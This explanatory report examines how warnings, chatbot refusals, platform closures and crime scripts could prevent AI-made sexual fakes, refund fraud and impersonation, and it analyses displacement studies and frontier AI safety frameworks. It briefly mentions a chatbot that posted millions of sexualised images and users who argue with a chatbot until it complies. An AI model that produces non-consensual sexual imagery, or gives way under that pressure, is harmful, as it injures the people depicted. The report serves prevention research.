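Some of this evidence applies almost directly to school pupils. A sexual fake of a fourteen-year-old is CSAM under the law of Britain and many other countries, so the wording used in the second decoy trial would be a fair warning to a pupil making one. The trial's bait was also a sexual picture of a woman, so it is closer to image abuse than the search studies are.

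Search engines would be a sensible place for such warnings, since a quarter of visits to the busiest nudify sites came from unpaid search results. A message there would reach some people before they chose a site.

People who are new to nudify tools may also learn more from a warning than people who look for CSAM, nearly all of whom know that it is illegal. A man who has just heard of an app that undresses photos may not know that sharing the result is a crime, or may never have thought about it. A small deterrent might stop people like the Australian perpetrators who acted out of curiosity and put in almost no effort.

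False alarms also do less harm when they trigger a warning than when they trigger a ban or police referral. Even if most alarms are false, showing innocent users two sentences does them little harm. Still, some people who rang Stop It Now after a warning on Pornhub were terrified that they were on a police watch list.

### Reasons to expect less

Making a sexual fake of an adult carries much less stigma than looking for CSAM, so any warning about the risk of getting caught has less effect. Suppose a warning raises the perceived chance of getting caught from 1 to 3 in 1,000. This adds $200 to the expected cost for someone who would pay $100,000 to avoid being exposed as a CSAM user, but only 10 cents for a pupil who expects a telling-off and would pay $50 to avoid it.

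Teenagers may also be harder to convince. Prichard and colleagues could not recruit anyone under 18, and they cite a 2011 study in which adolescents rated a warning that police might be called as less effective than adults did. They argue that their message would fare better because it simply states the law. Their argument is plausible but untested on teenagers, the age group that matters most in schools.

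Removing an excuse is difficult when the person sincerely believes it. Most of the men in the Australian interviews accepted that sexual deepfakes can do harm but exempted their own. A message that "this hurts people" would have to persuade them that their own joke does too. This can go wrong, as in the reThink conversations, where some users typed that they had done nothing illegal and swore at the chatbot. The chatbot handled only about half of the typed conversations in the sample appropriately.

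Even for CSAM, one message may not suit everybody. Safe Online (2026) points out that warnings tend to address people with a sexual interest in children, though many viewers have other motives. A helpline for that group would make little sense to a man who wants to humiliate his former partner, and a bored fourteen-year-old is unlikely to think he needs therapy. It is an open question what "other course" a warning should offer either of them. A link to advice on coping with a break-up might suit the man, and the boy may only need a reason to close the page.

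The operators' interests also differ. Pornhub and Google don't want CSAM on their services, so they have a reason to display warnings and to let researchers examine the results. A nudify site sells the images that a warning would discourage people from making. Warnings would therefore have to come from search engines, app stores and advertising networks, and would not reach the half of visitors who go straight to a site's address.

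*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) names financial gain as one of perpetrators' main motives. An appeal to conscience probably has little effect on someone who sells deepfakes for a living, though that description doesn't fit the pupil well.

A warning in search results would probably stop some first attempts at image abuse, but the size of the effect is unknown. The 17 to 22 points found in the second decoy trial should not be used as a forecast, because that trial measured a single click. The stronger reason to try warnings is that they cost little.

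### Warnings on searches for intimate images

*Think Twice Before You Search* (Rao and Thakur, 2025), from the American digital-rights group the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), considers messages for people who use search engines or social media to look for intimate images shared without consent, whether real or AI-generated. It treats search as a neglected step that can lead people to share such images, make them, or see them as normal. The message designs grew out of a working group of technology companies, survivors' organisations and privacy experts, according to CDT's *November U.S. Newsletter* (2025).

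CDT's focus on search widens the audience for warnings beyond people who want to make fakes. A man who searches for leaked pictures of an actress, or for fakes of a woman at work, may never use a nudify tool, but he adds to the demand for what others produce. The warning he sees should be about viewing and sharing such images, while a warning on searches for nudify tools should be about making fakes.

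The audience will also include victims checking whether a picture of them has spread. Google's redesign had the same problem because some people who type CSAM-related searches are survivors or worried relatives. Its box puts help for the searcher first, with links for victims and for reporting below. A box for intimate images could use the same layout but would probably need to put the victim's link higher, because victims are likely to make up more of the searchers. It should also avoid accusing the reader. "Your search has been flagged" would frighten victims, whereas "Sharing a sexual image of someone without their consent can be a crime" is useful to both victims and offenders.

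The design features Prichard and colleagues draw from older research on safety labels also apply here. A warning should catch the eye, be short, state the specific harm and how to avoid it, and come from a source people believe. A message from a regulator or a known charity may therefore work better than one from an unfamiliar website.

Search companies have little legal reason to do this yet. Britain's online safety codes call for large search services to show warnings on CSAM searches, and Ofcom strengthened them in 2024 to recommend that an expert in deterring these offences help write the messages. According to Smith and colleagues, the requirement doesn't apply to other kinds of service.

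### Refusals as warnings

An image generator that refuses to digitally undress someone prevents that image. Its refusal is the only message the user is certain to see when making the request, so it could also serve as a warning.

A bare refusal such as "I can't help with that" does little to convey the risk or counter the user's excuses. The user may take it for a technical fault or an overcautious filter, rephrase the request, and then try another tool. A fuller reply could address both risk and excuses by explaining that sexual images of real people without their consent hurt them and may be illegal. It could then offer other help, such as advice on dealing with anger at a former partner. The reply should give the reason for the refusal without revealing which words triggered it, since knowing them would help people get round the filter.

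The search studies are a reasonable guide to what such wording could achieve, because Google also withheld the material and varied only the message. They suggest it would modestly reduce repeat requests and produce a small number of clicks for help. Unlike search users, chatbot users can argue with a refusal. This may matter because the model can respond to an excuse, but the user can also keep arguing until it complies.

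There is still no direct evidence from AI products. Smith and colleagues list AI among the sectors where warnings are live or in development. In May 2026 they announced randomised comparisons of different messages in the adult and AI sectors, but they have not yet reported results. The Lucy Faithfull Foundation is developing a generative successor to reThink with two Swedish universities. The new chatbot is trained in motivational interviewing, a counselling method that draws out a person's own reasons to change. It could respond better than prewritten replies to a man who insists he did nothing wrong, but it would need careful testing, because a chatbot that agreed with him would strengthen his excuse.

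An AI company could run a good experiment fairly cheaply. It would refuse every request to sexualise a real person, as it should anyway, and randomly assign users one of four replies: a bare refusal, or a refusal with a message about the law, a message about harm to the person in the picture, or an offer of help. The company would then measure whether the same account made another such request within 30 days, on any device. None of the search studies could follow a person from one device to another. If 40 percent of users repeated the request after a bare refusal, about 2,300 users in each group would give a good chance of detecting a fall to 36 percent. The company still could not tell from its logs whether those who stopped asking had given up or had found a nudify tool instead.

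## Displacement: whether blocked offenders go elsewhere

Any of the measures described so far might only send an offender elsewhere. If everyone who could no longer get an app from an app store used a website instead, removing the app would protect nobody.

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* distinguishes five ways offenders can shift. They can change the time, for example by waiting to claim a refund with a fake photo of a broken lamp until the Christmas rush, when the shop is too busy to check. They can change the place, by moving from one nudify site to another, or the target, by cheating a shop that doesn't ask for the lamp back. They can change the method, by breaking a real lamp, or the offence, by spreading a rumour about a classmate instead of a fake nude. If a seller of fakes goes to prison and somebody else takes over his customers, criminologists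 call it replacement rather than displacement, because the first seller has stopped.

Displacement can still leave people better off. A pupil who posts a crude drawing because he couldn't make a realistic fake has probably done less harm than the fake would have done. Criminologists call this benign displacement. Displacement is malign if, for example, a chatbot refuses a man's request and he then joins a forum whose members make worse pictures for him and share them.

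The opposite of displacement is diffusion of benefits, a fall in crime beyond the places or targets that a measure covered. It can happen because offenders don't know exactly where a measure applies. For example, a customer who falsely claims refunds for broken goods may hear that one shop now asks for the goods back and assume that others do too.

### What 102 evaluations found

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of situational measures. Many of these looked for several kinds of displacement, which gave 574 observations. Displacement appeared in 26 percent of the observations and diffusion of benefits in 27 percent. In the 13 studies that allowed a comparison, any crime that moved to another place tended to be less than the crime prevented.

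The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* breaks down 572 of the observations by kind.

| What could change | Observations | Displacement | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

Displacement and diffusion appear about equally often only when the figures for place are included. Across the other four kinds, displacement appeared in 84 of 300 observations (28 percent) and diffusion in 52 (17 percent). The figures for place also carry over least well to the internet. Criminologists expect burglars to stay near areas they know, because a strange neighbourhood takes effort to learn and carries more risk. Someone blocked from one nudify site, however, can find another with a single search, and it will work in much the same way.

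The percentages measure how often researchers saw signs of displacement, not how much crime moved. Many of the evaluations also had weak designs. Some displacement would not have shown up in any count, for example if a burglar took up internet fraud.

The center's guidance is more useful on who is likely to move. Career criminals and people who offend for money tend to look for another opportunity, while opportunists more often give up. When Sweden tightened identity checks on cheques, researchers found no shift to other likely crimes. After police and street closures disrupted a street prostitution market in London, many of the women left the trade, which they had taken up only because it was an easy way to make money. By this reasoning, a pupil acting on a whim would probably give up, while someone who sells fakes for a living would probably look for another way to make them. The customer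 with the lamp is harder to classify because he wants only a small amount of money.

### Measuring how much of the gain is lost

In 2003 Kate Bowers and Shane Johnson proposed a way to compare displacement with the crime prevented, called the weighted displacement quotient. A guide from the US Justice Department's COPS Office, which supports community policing, gives the formula:

quotient = (*D*₂/*C*₂ − *D*₁/*C*₁) ÷ (*R*₂/*C*₂ − *R*₁/*C*₁)

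*R* is the number of crimes in the area with the new measure, and *D* is the number in a neighbouring area where offenders might go. *C* is the number in a control area, which should be similar but which neither the measure nor the displaced offenders should reach. The numbers 1 and 2 mean before and after the measure.

Suppose that crime in the treated area falls from 100 to 60, crime in the neighbouring area rises from 50 to 60, and the control area stays at 200. Then the quotient is

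(60/200 − 50/200) ÷ (60/200 − 100/200) = 0.05 ÷ −0.20 = −0.25.

Of the 40 crimes prevented in one area, 10 reappeared next door, so a quarter of the gain is lost. When a measure has reduced crime in its own area, a quotient between 0 and −1 means displacement cancelled part of the gain. A quotient below −1 means the increase next door was larger than the gain, and a quotient above 0 means the neighbouring area benefited too.

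The control area can change the result completely. If crime there had risen from 200 to 240, the neighbouring area's rise from 50 to 60 would have matched the general trend, and the quotient would be zero.

The guide applies the formula to a police project in a deprived neighbourhood in Lancashire, England. Crime fell from 207 to 110 there and from 178 to 157 in the surrounding area, while the control area rose from 308 to 318. These numbers give a quotient of about 0.26, so the surrounding area gained roughly a quarter as much as the neighbourhood itself. (The guide prints 0.41, apparently through a slip in the arithmetic.)

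The quotient doesn't show whether a change could be due to chance, and a rise from 50 to 60 easily could be. Guerette's *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion* lists a later version, the weighted displacement difference, that can be tested for significance. Online, it is also hard to choose the neighbouring area. If pupils move from an app to a private chat group, nobody can count what happens there.

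### Reddit's ban in 2018

The first large community for sexual deepfakes was a section of Reddit that lasted about two months. Reddit banned it in February 2018, and MrDeepfakes went online eight days later. Timmerman, Mehta and colleagues (2023), in *Studying the Online Deepfake Community*, compared the two. From January 2020 to August 2021, the MrDeepfakes discussion forum averaged 725 posts a month, about 9.5 percent of the number in the Reddit community's busiest month.

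On that measure, most of the activity did not reappear on MrDeepfakes. But the busiest month on Reddit came during a burst of press coverage, so activity would probably have fallen anyway. Some users may have gone to places that the researchers didn't measure, and the count leaves out videos, the new site's main business. The number of videos later grew, and by November 2023 Han and colleagues found 42,986 on the site, with more than 1.5 billion views.

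The new community was also more commercial. Reddit users had posted about seven requests a month for paid deepfakes, whereas MrDeepfakes had 70 threads in its paid-request section in August 2021 alone. Timmerman and colleagues add that Reddit's ban removed technical advice along with the sexual content. That looks like malign displacement, at least for people who wanted to learn face-swapping for film effects, because they then had few places to ask except a site where 98.5 percent of requests were for sexual material.

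In *Dealing with deepfakes*, Kikerpill, Siibak and Valli (2021) studied how Reddit users reacted to the ban by analysing 582 comments on the company's announcement. They adapted the 25 situational techniques for online platforms and used them in the analysis. Users complained that the new rules were sudden and poorly reasoned, and that Reddit enforced its rules inconsistently. The researchers concluded that enforcement seemed to depend on outside influences such as press attention and money.

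These complaints matter for prevention because clear rules are supposed to remove excuses. Someone who thinks a company acted only to avoid bad publicity can easily tell himself that he did nothing wrong. However, the comments record only people's opinions of the rules, so they can't show who moved to another site.

### The closure of MrDeepfakes

On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which made it a crime to publish fake intimate images of someone without consent. A week later MrDeepfakes closed, saying that a "critical service provider" had withdrawn permanently. Nobody has confirmed that the two events were connected.

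In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro of Princeton University examined what happened next on three other forums. They withheld the names of two, here called Forum A and Forum B. The third was a 4chan board where people ask others to find or make sexual images. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from that board, 86.1 percent asked for a synthetic image of a real person, often someone the poster described as a girlfriend, wife, co-worker or classmate.

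The data run from November 2024 to September 2025. To estimate what would have happened without the two events, the researchers built a *synthetic control* for each section that hosted fakes. This is a weighted average of other sexual sections of the same forum, with the weights chosen so that the average follows the fakes section closely before the events:

gap = *Y* − (*w*₁*X*₁ + *w*₂*X*₂ + …)

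*Y* is the number of posts in the fakes section in a given week, each *X* is the number in another section, and the weights, *w*, add up to 1. If the events had no effect, the gap should stay near zero afterwards.

A gap can also open by chance, so the researchers ran placebo tests. They treated each of the other sections as if it were the affected one, built a synthetic control for it, and compared the size of its gaps before and after April. If the fakes section changes more than every placebo, it ranks first, and its p-value is 1 divided by the number of sections compared.

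| Section and measure | Average weekly gap | Rank | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan requests, posts | +3,294 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |
| Forum A fakes, posts | +737 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Forum A fakes, newly active contributors | +111 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Forum B "AI-generated", posts | +103 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Forum B "AI-generated", newly active contributors | +11 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
| Forum B "Fakes", posts | +17 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
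| Forum B "Celebrities", posts | −65 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |

Some of these gaps are large. Forum A's fakes section had about 1,500 posts a week over the whole study, and the 4chan board had about 10,000. None of the seven measures fell significantly, so the study provides no evidence that the law and the closure reduced the sharing of fakes on these forums.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro go further and conclude that the events caused an increase by pushing activity from one platform to others. The evidence for that is weaker. They count the 4chan result as significant because its p-value of 0.100 is the lowest that ten sections allow, but that is above the usual threshold of 0.05. 4chan had also been offline from 14 to 25 April and came back only three days before the vote, so the request board may have recovered from the outage faster than the other boards.

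Posts on Forum A began to diverge from the synthetic control in mid-March, well before the vote and while MrDeepfakes was still open. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with a starting date of 16 March, the British deadline for websites to assess the risk of illegal content. The average gap hardly changed, at 763 posts a week, but the contrast between the periods before and after became much sharper. Users may have anticipated the American law or reacted to the British one.

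Better AI tools are another possible cause. The comparison sections mostly contained ordinary pornography, so an improvement in image or video generators during 2025 would have raised posts only in the AI sections. On Forum B, posts labelled "AI-generated" dipped until mid-June and then climbed steeply, which is rather late for a reaction to a closure on 5 May. That label also covers pictures of people who don't exist. The "Fakes" label, for images altered to look like someone else, is closer to synthetic intimate imagery, and posts under it followed their expected trend. Some users may also have started labelling the same material differently.

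### Movement or growth

MrDeepfakes was too small to account for all of Forum A's gain. The best available count is 48,734 posts, from data that Han and colleagues collected in October and November 2023. The site had been open for less than six years by then, so it averaged about 160 posts a week. Forum A gained 737 a week, more than four times as many.

If every lost post had reappeared on Forum A, displacement would explain about 160 of the 737 posts gained there, and the rest would have to be growth. A loss of 160 in one place and a gain of 737 in another gives a quotient of about −4.6. Movement alone can't produce a figure that far below −1, because offenders can't move more activity than was lost.

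The comparison is rough because posts on MrDeepfakes were mostly videos, while a post on Forum A may be a few pictures or a link. MrDeepfakes also grew quickly after 2021, so its weekly rate at the end was probably well above its average. Even so, adding all 43,350 messages from its discussion forum would raise the average to only about 310 a week. The most plausible explanation is growth as well as displacement, though the study did not track individuals from one site to another.

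Part of the growth may have come from publicity. People learn that such material exists from news of a ban or closure, and one MrDeepfakes user said press coverage had brought 100,000 people to the original Reddit community.

The study tested the law before anyone was enforcing it against platforms. IAPP's *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, a briefing from an association of privacy professionals, explains that the criminal ban applied when the president signed the law on 19 May 2025. The platforms' duties to remove reported images began a year later, more than seven months after the study's data end. Those duties may still make little difference on these forums, because Forum A appears to ignore removal requests and 4chan deletes posts within days, often before a victim could have them removed.

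Prosecutors have since used the law more forcefully. In June 2026 American authorities seized the web addresses of two sites that published sexual fakes of famous women, according to the Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. French police arrested the alleged operator of one of them. Malwarebytes' *Deepfake posting sites depicting famous women taken down by feds* (2026) reports that investigators counted about 300,000 images, 7,000 videos and 200,000 user accounts. An arrest may deter other operators more than the loss of a service provider does, because an operator can replace a provider. But the seizure came a month after the removal duties began, so a study would again have trouble separating the effects of the two events.

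### Forum regulars and casual offenders

These counts cover only people who found a forum and posted on it, so they miss a pupil who uses an app once and shows the result to friends on his phone. Forums also depend heavily on their most committed members, whom criminologists would expect to move elsewhere. On MrDeepfakes, 657 users uploaded more than 95 percent of the videos.

In the earlier example, an image editor has 950 casual users who would make one abusive image each and 50 obsessive users who would make 40 each. If the editor closes, and all 50 obsessive users but only one in five casual users move to another tool, the number of images falls by about a quarter, from 2,950 to 2,190, but the number of offenders falls by about three-quarters, from 1,000 to 240. A researcher who counted posts on a forum for enthusiasts would see the 50 arrive and might conclude that the closure had failed.

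The one-in-five figure is a guess, and some of the evidence suggests that casual users move too. More than 90 percent of the buyers on MrDeepfakes made only one public request, so the site had many occasional customers. Forum A and Forum B both gained contributors who had not posted there for two months. The 4chan board requires no account and attracts requests about classmates and co-workers, so its users resemble low-resource individual offenders more than the regulars of a video site do. Other users fulfil some requests there, but Cui and colleagues could match only 23 percent of the 4chan requests they collected to a response. A person who moves from a working app to a request board may therefore end up without a picture.

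A better test would follow the users of a nudify site that closes. Some research companies pay volunteers to have their browsing recorded. A researcher could compare volunteers who had used the closed site with those who had used a similar site that stayed open, and count how many in each group used any nudify tool in the month after the closure. These volunteers may be unusually careful about what they visit, and few would be under 18. But the sample would at least include people who use these tools without joining a forum.

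### Open-weight models as an escape route

Forum regulars can avoid most of the controls companies impose by running an open-weight model on their own computers. Closing a website doesn't affect a model they have already downloaded. Some MrDeepfakes users predicted that deepfakes would survive any law as long as developers kept working on the open tools.

Closing a forum can still hinder offenders. Han and colleagues found that the main obstacles to making a convincing deepfake video were getting enough pictures of the face, learning the software and having a powerful computer. MrDeepfakes helped its members with all three through guides and advice. Without such a forum, a beginner would find an open-weight model much harder to use, although experienced users could soon start another one.

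Even people who know about open-weight models often want someone else to do the work. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) examined a model-sharing site where users offer rewards for custom AI content. It found 321 requests for deepfakes of real people, 289 of which targeted women. Only 24 were openly sexual, but more may have had a sexual purpose, since *Deepfakes on Demand* suggests that people who publish deepfake models hide their sexual purpose to comply with site rules.

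Whether a casual offender goes elsewhere depends on how much harder the next-easiest tool is to use. The bored pupil in the earlier example valued a fake nude at $3, and the effort and risk of making it were equivalent to $1.50. If his usual site closed and finding another took 50 cents' worth of searching, he would still go ahead. If the only alternative was spending an evening setting up a model at home, he would probably give up. Closing the easy routes is therefore still useful despite open-weight models, provided that enough routes close together. Removing one app while hundreds of similar ones remain would hardly affect him, and neither would limiting one version of a chatbot if another version still did what he wanted, as happened with Grok.

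Open-weight models help casual offenders indirectly, because the operator of a nudify site can run one without depending on a developer who might cut off access. An article from USENIX, an association for computing researchers, describes how some nudify services let other people build sites on their systems. This makes it easy to replace a site that closes, but shutting down the underlying service could disable all the sites that rely on it.

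The difficulty of setting up an image generator may not protect the pupil's classmates for long. AI agents can already install and configure software, and they would have little reason to refuse a request to set one up, since it is innocent in itself. The pupil would then need only a computer powerful enough to run the model.

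## Building the threat model: three offences step by step

A pupil who makes a fake nude, a customer who fakes a broken lamp and a man who impersonates his former partner all have to complete several steps. Writing the steps down in order helps a defender see who could interrupt each one and what the offender would do next. Derek Cornish (1994) gave criminologists a method for this, the crime script, in *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention*.

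Cornish took the idea from cognitive science. Roger Schank and Robert Abelson had suggested in 1977 that people know what to do in a restaurant because they have a mental script for it: enter, wait for a table, order, eat, pay, leave. Cornish thought many crimes follow a similar routine. In his general version, the offender prepares, enters the setting, waits for the right conditions or creates them, carries out the main act, deals with the aftermath and leaves.

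The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 35* applies this to joyriding, which it divides into seven stages: getting tools, entering a car park, loitering without attracting notice, choosing a car, taking it, driving out and getting rid of it. An immobiliser works at the moment of theft, but barriers, patrols and an attendant at the exit work at other stages, and someone who thought only about the theft might not consider them.

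Researchers have also written scripts for crimes committed on computers. *Toward a More Structured Crime Modelling Method* (Dehghanniri and Borrion) reproduces a script for an employee who defrauds an employer. The employee waits until colleagues leave their offices, uses their computers to set up a false customer account, and approves fictitious invoices. Automatic screen locks would interrupt this fraud well before any invoice existed.

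Like any situational measure, a script has to be specific. Cornish recommends starting from one real case, such as a mugging on the subway, adding similar ones, and generalising only with caution. The script also depends on the offender's purpose, since someone who steals a car for a joyride and someone who steals it for export do different things next. Similarly, a pupil who makes a fake nude for laughs needs an audience, so removing the picture from a group chat would hinder them. It would not hinder a blackmailer, who may show the picture only to the victim.

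### Three scripts

A defender turns a script into a threat model by stating what the offender has and listing the possible defences at each step. The table below does this for three low-resource individual offenders.

| Step | Resource required | Who could intervene | Friction available | Likely displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pupil makes and shares a fake nude** | | | | |
| Gets a photo | One ordinary picture | Friends, school | Restricted access to school albums | Another photo, or a new one |
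| Finds a tool | A few minutes | Search engines, app stores, advertising networks | Removal from results, warnings, age checks | Another site or app |
| Makes the image | A free trial or about a dollar | Tool's operator, hosts, payment firms | No free images (refusal is better) | Another tool, or a crude edit |
| Shares it | A group chat and an audience | Recipients, messaging platform | A prompt before sending | Showing it on a phone |
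| Aftermath: others pass it on | Friends who keep quiet | School, parents, platform, police | Limits on forwarding | Another chat or platform |
| **Customer claims a refund with a generated photo** | | | | |
| Orders the goods | An account and the price | Shop, marketplace | Lower limits for new accounts | A shop without limits |
| Makes the photo | An image generator | Generator's developer | Very little, since honest edits look the same | Another generator, or real damage |
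| Submits the claim | A few minutes | Clerk, detection software | More photos, a signed declaration, a video call | A claim that the parcel never came |
| Gets the money | A believable account history | Shop | Random requests to return the goods | Another shop |
| Aftermath: claims again | An open account | Shop, marketplace, friends | Returns required after several claims | A new account |
| **Former partner harasses by impersonation** | | | | |
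| Gathers pictures and details | Knowledge from the relationship | Mutual friends, social network | Hiding the former partner's posts from him | Friends' accounts |
| Sets up a fake profile | An email address and an hour | Platform | Identity check or waiting period | Another platform |
| Produces messages or images | A chatbot or image generator | AI provider | Few free uses (refusal is better) | Another model, or writing by hand |
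| Contacts people as her | An account that stays open | Recipients, friends, platform | Message limits for new accounts | Email or phone |
| Aftermath: starts again | Persistence | Platform, police, his family | Checks on pictures removed before | Another platform, or approaching her in person |

The refund script uses AI in only one step, and that step is a poor place for a defence because a developer can't easily tell whether a picture of a cracked lamp is for a dishonest refund claim or an insurance leaflet. The shop controls the later steps, including the payment, and can ask for the lamp back.

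The pupil relies on a few large companies to find a tool, so a change by one of them affects many pupils at once. The next good opportunity to intervene comes when he shares the picture. If he shows it around on his phone, no company can intervene, but a friend can refuse to pass it on.

The harasser's script repeats, because he makes a new profile whenever a platform removes one. If a profile takes an hour to make and stays up for 48 hours, he can keep one online continuously by working an hour every two days. If the platform removed each profile after two hours, he would need to work twelve hours a day. Faster removal therefore protects his former partner and makes the harassment much more tiring, until he gets software to make the profiles for him.

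Cornish treated displacement partly as a change of direction within a script. He expected beginners and occasional offenders to have poorly developed scripts, and experienced offenders to know several ways round an obstacle they have met before. This is a good reason to expect the bored pupil to give up sooner than a man who has made forty fake profiles. But offenders develop their scripts mainly by overcoming obstacles, so a series of small ones may teach a persistent offender a good deal. A general chatbot may narrow the gap between beginners and experienced offenders by suggesting an alternative that a beginner would not have thought of.

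These three scripts are composites. The impersonation script draws on court cases, including one offender far more skilled than this class of offender, and the pupil script draws partly on interviews with adults. Dehghanniri and Borrion found 83 studies with details of how researchers build crime scripts, and sorted the work into eight stages, the last of which is evaluating the script. None of the studies explicitly dealt with that stage. To evaluate the pupil script, two people could independently record which steps occurred, and in what order, in 30 school cases not used to write it. If half of the pupils got the picture from somebody else, the script would need a second branch.

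The cases should include failed attacks. In their work on identity theft, Dehghanniri and Borrion decided to model attacks that a security measure stopped as well as those that succeeded. A script based only on successful attacks can describe how offenders succeed, but it gives little idea of which defences stop them.

### Comparing two measures

The table contains more measures than any school or shop could adopt. To compare them, a defender can estimate the harm an offence does in a year:

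expected harm = *N* × *a* × *s* × *h*

Here *N* is the number of people tempted, *a* is the chance that a tempted person makes an attempt, *s* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* is the average harm of a success. (In the earlier school example, *N* was the number of pupils and *s* was the share able to make a fake.) Friction mostly lowers *a*, guardians who interrupt an attempt lower *s*, and quick removal and support for the victim lower *h*.

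All the numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose that 800 pupils in a school district feel tempted to make a fake nude of a classmate in a given year, that 10 percent of them try, and that 75 percent of those who try make one and share it. Suppose also that each classmate depicted then misses ten days of school on average. Missed days are a crude measure of the harm, but a school can count them. The total is

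800 × 0.10 × 0.75 × 10 = 600 days.

Search engines and app stores could remove the tools, which would halve attempts from 80 to 40. Schools could adopt a plan for responding to reports, under which staff separate the pupils, stop the picture from spreading and support the classmate. This would halve the missed days per case from ten to five. Either measure alone would reduce the total to 300 days, because halving any one factor halves the product.

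In practice, each measure would be only partly effective. Some pupils who couldn't find their first choice of tool would find another, and the response plan would help only when an adult heard about the picture. If *d* is the share of those pupils who find another tool, and *q* is the share of cases that adults hear about, removing the tools saves 300 × (1 − *d*) days and the response plan saves 300 × *q*.

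Suppose adults hear about half of the cases. The least certain input is *d*, because no study has followed casual users after their usual tool disappeared.

| Deterred pupils who find another tool | Days saved by removing tools | Days saved by the response plan |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 240 | 150 |
| 50% | 150 | 150 |
| 80% | 60 | 150 |

The ranking changes at 50 percent. A district that thinks most pupils would give up should press for the removal of tools, and one that thinks most would keep looking should start with the response plan. Districts don't know which is true, which is a reason to do both if they have the resources. With *d* at 20 percent, the two together would save 330 days. That is less than the sum of 240 and 150 because removing the tools leaves fewer cases for the plan to address.

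Other uncertain inputs don't affect the ranking. If 8,000 pupils felt tempted instead of 800, every figure in the table would be ten times as large, but the same measure would still be better. The number tempted still matters for deciding whether either measure is worth its cost.

Average harm can also be misleading. Suppose that 58 of the 60 classmates miss five days each and the other two miss 155 each, again 600 days in total. Adults would probably hear about the two worst cases. If they heard about those and 28 of the others, the plan would cover 450 of the 600 days and save 225 instead of 150. The ranking would then change if as few as 25 percent of deterred pupils found another tool.

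If nobody switched tools, removing them would save as many days as a response plan that reached every case. But removing the tools would prevent fakes of 30 classmates, while under the response plan all 60 would still have had fakes made of them. That seems to favour prevention, since nobody can be sure of recalling a picture once others have it. The response plan, however, works just as well when the pupil used an open-weight model at home.

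### The threat models AI companies publish

AI companies also publish threat models, but for much larger harms. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. All of the policies use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model could pose a severe risk and would need new safeguards.

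A threshold of this kind suits a danger that doesn't exist until some model becomes good enough, but it suits the three offences here poorly because image generators passed that level some time ago. The harm now depends on how easily people can get a tool, how much it costs and who notices.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has five criteria for the risks OpenAI tracks most closely. The capability must be measurable, and there must be a plausible way for it to cause severe harm. The harm itself must be severe, new (the same people couldn't have done it at the same cost with the tools of 2021), and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A fake nude of a classmate meets most of these criteria fairly well. It is easy to trace how the harm comes about, a tester can check whether a model will make the picture, and the harm is hard to undo. The harm is less clearly new,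 since crude tools for this existed in 2021, and it falls far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm.

The other companies set similar thresholds. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" to mean harms such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. In April 2026, Google added a lower tier for risks that are significant but not severe. So far the tier covers risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, automated AI research, and models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Google may extend it to other risks, which could include frequent smaller harms.

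OpenAI has moved some broader harms out of its framework. Fortune (2025) reported that the April 2025 version stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, and that safety experts disagreed about the changes. OpenAI's public policy agenda (2026) lists deepfakes under "AI resilience", separately from the safety of its most advanced models. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a new version of the framework was on the way.

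There is a good case for putting severe harm first. Suppose a safeguard cuts the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. It saves five lives a year on average, although in almost every year nobody would notice a difference. Society also can't learn to prevent such attacks by letting a few happen and adjusting, as a shop can with refunds. The abilities in question already exist. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a model that can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

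A developer also has more control over severe risks. If only a handful of models can help with an attack, a refusal by one of them removes much of the opportunity. But a pupil whose chatbot refuses to make a nude image of a classmate can turn to many nudify sites. OpenAI justifies its high bar more simply, saying that the most severe risks should get attention in proportion to their size.

The first reason to model smaller harms separately is that they are already happening. xAI is one of the twelve developers with a published policy on severe risks, yet its chatbot posted an estimated three million sexualised images in 11 days. Not all of those were abusive, but the estimate shows that a policy for catastrophes can fail to prevent a very large number of smaller harms. No single image would come close to a severity threshold, and the thresholds don't cover the images' combined harm.

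Smaller harms are also much easier to study. A company can run experiments and count refused requests, victim reports and repeat offenders every month, but it can't observe whether its estimate of a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster was right. A threat model for these offences would therefore rely on counts and trials, whereas severe-risk frameworks have to rely on pre-release tests and expert judgment.

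The companies can fairly reply that they already deal with these harms in other ways, such as through usage policies. But there is no public account of the steps in each common offence, the safeguard at each step and how often that safeguard works. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether a company has a sound plan for lone harassers or just a rule against harassment. Writing this account would take money and staff, but mostly not the biologists and security researchers who test for severe risks. Prioritising severe harm is therefore a weak reason to go without a threat model for common offences, though it is a good reason to keep the two threat models separate.

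### Anticipating the next offence

In *Identifying and preventing future forms of crimes using situational crime prevention* (2024), Shane Johnson, a crime scientist at University College London, writes that universities, police and governments have mostly reacted to new kinds of crime after they appeared. He notes that traditional crime has been falling in most countries, while estimates for England and Wales suggest that online fraud and related offences are now as common as traditional offences. He argues that thinking systematically about the future can help identify new opportunities for crime, including those that involve AI.

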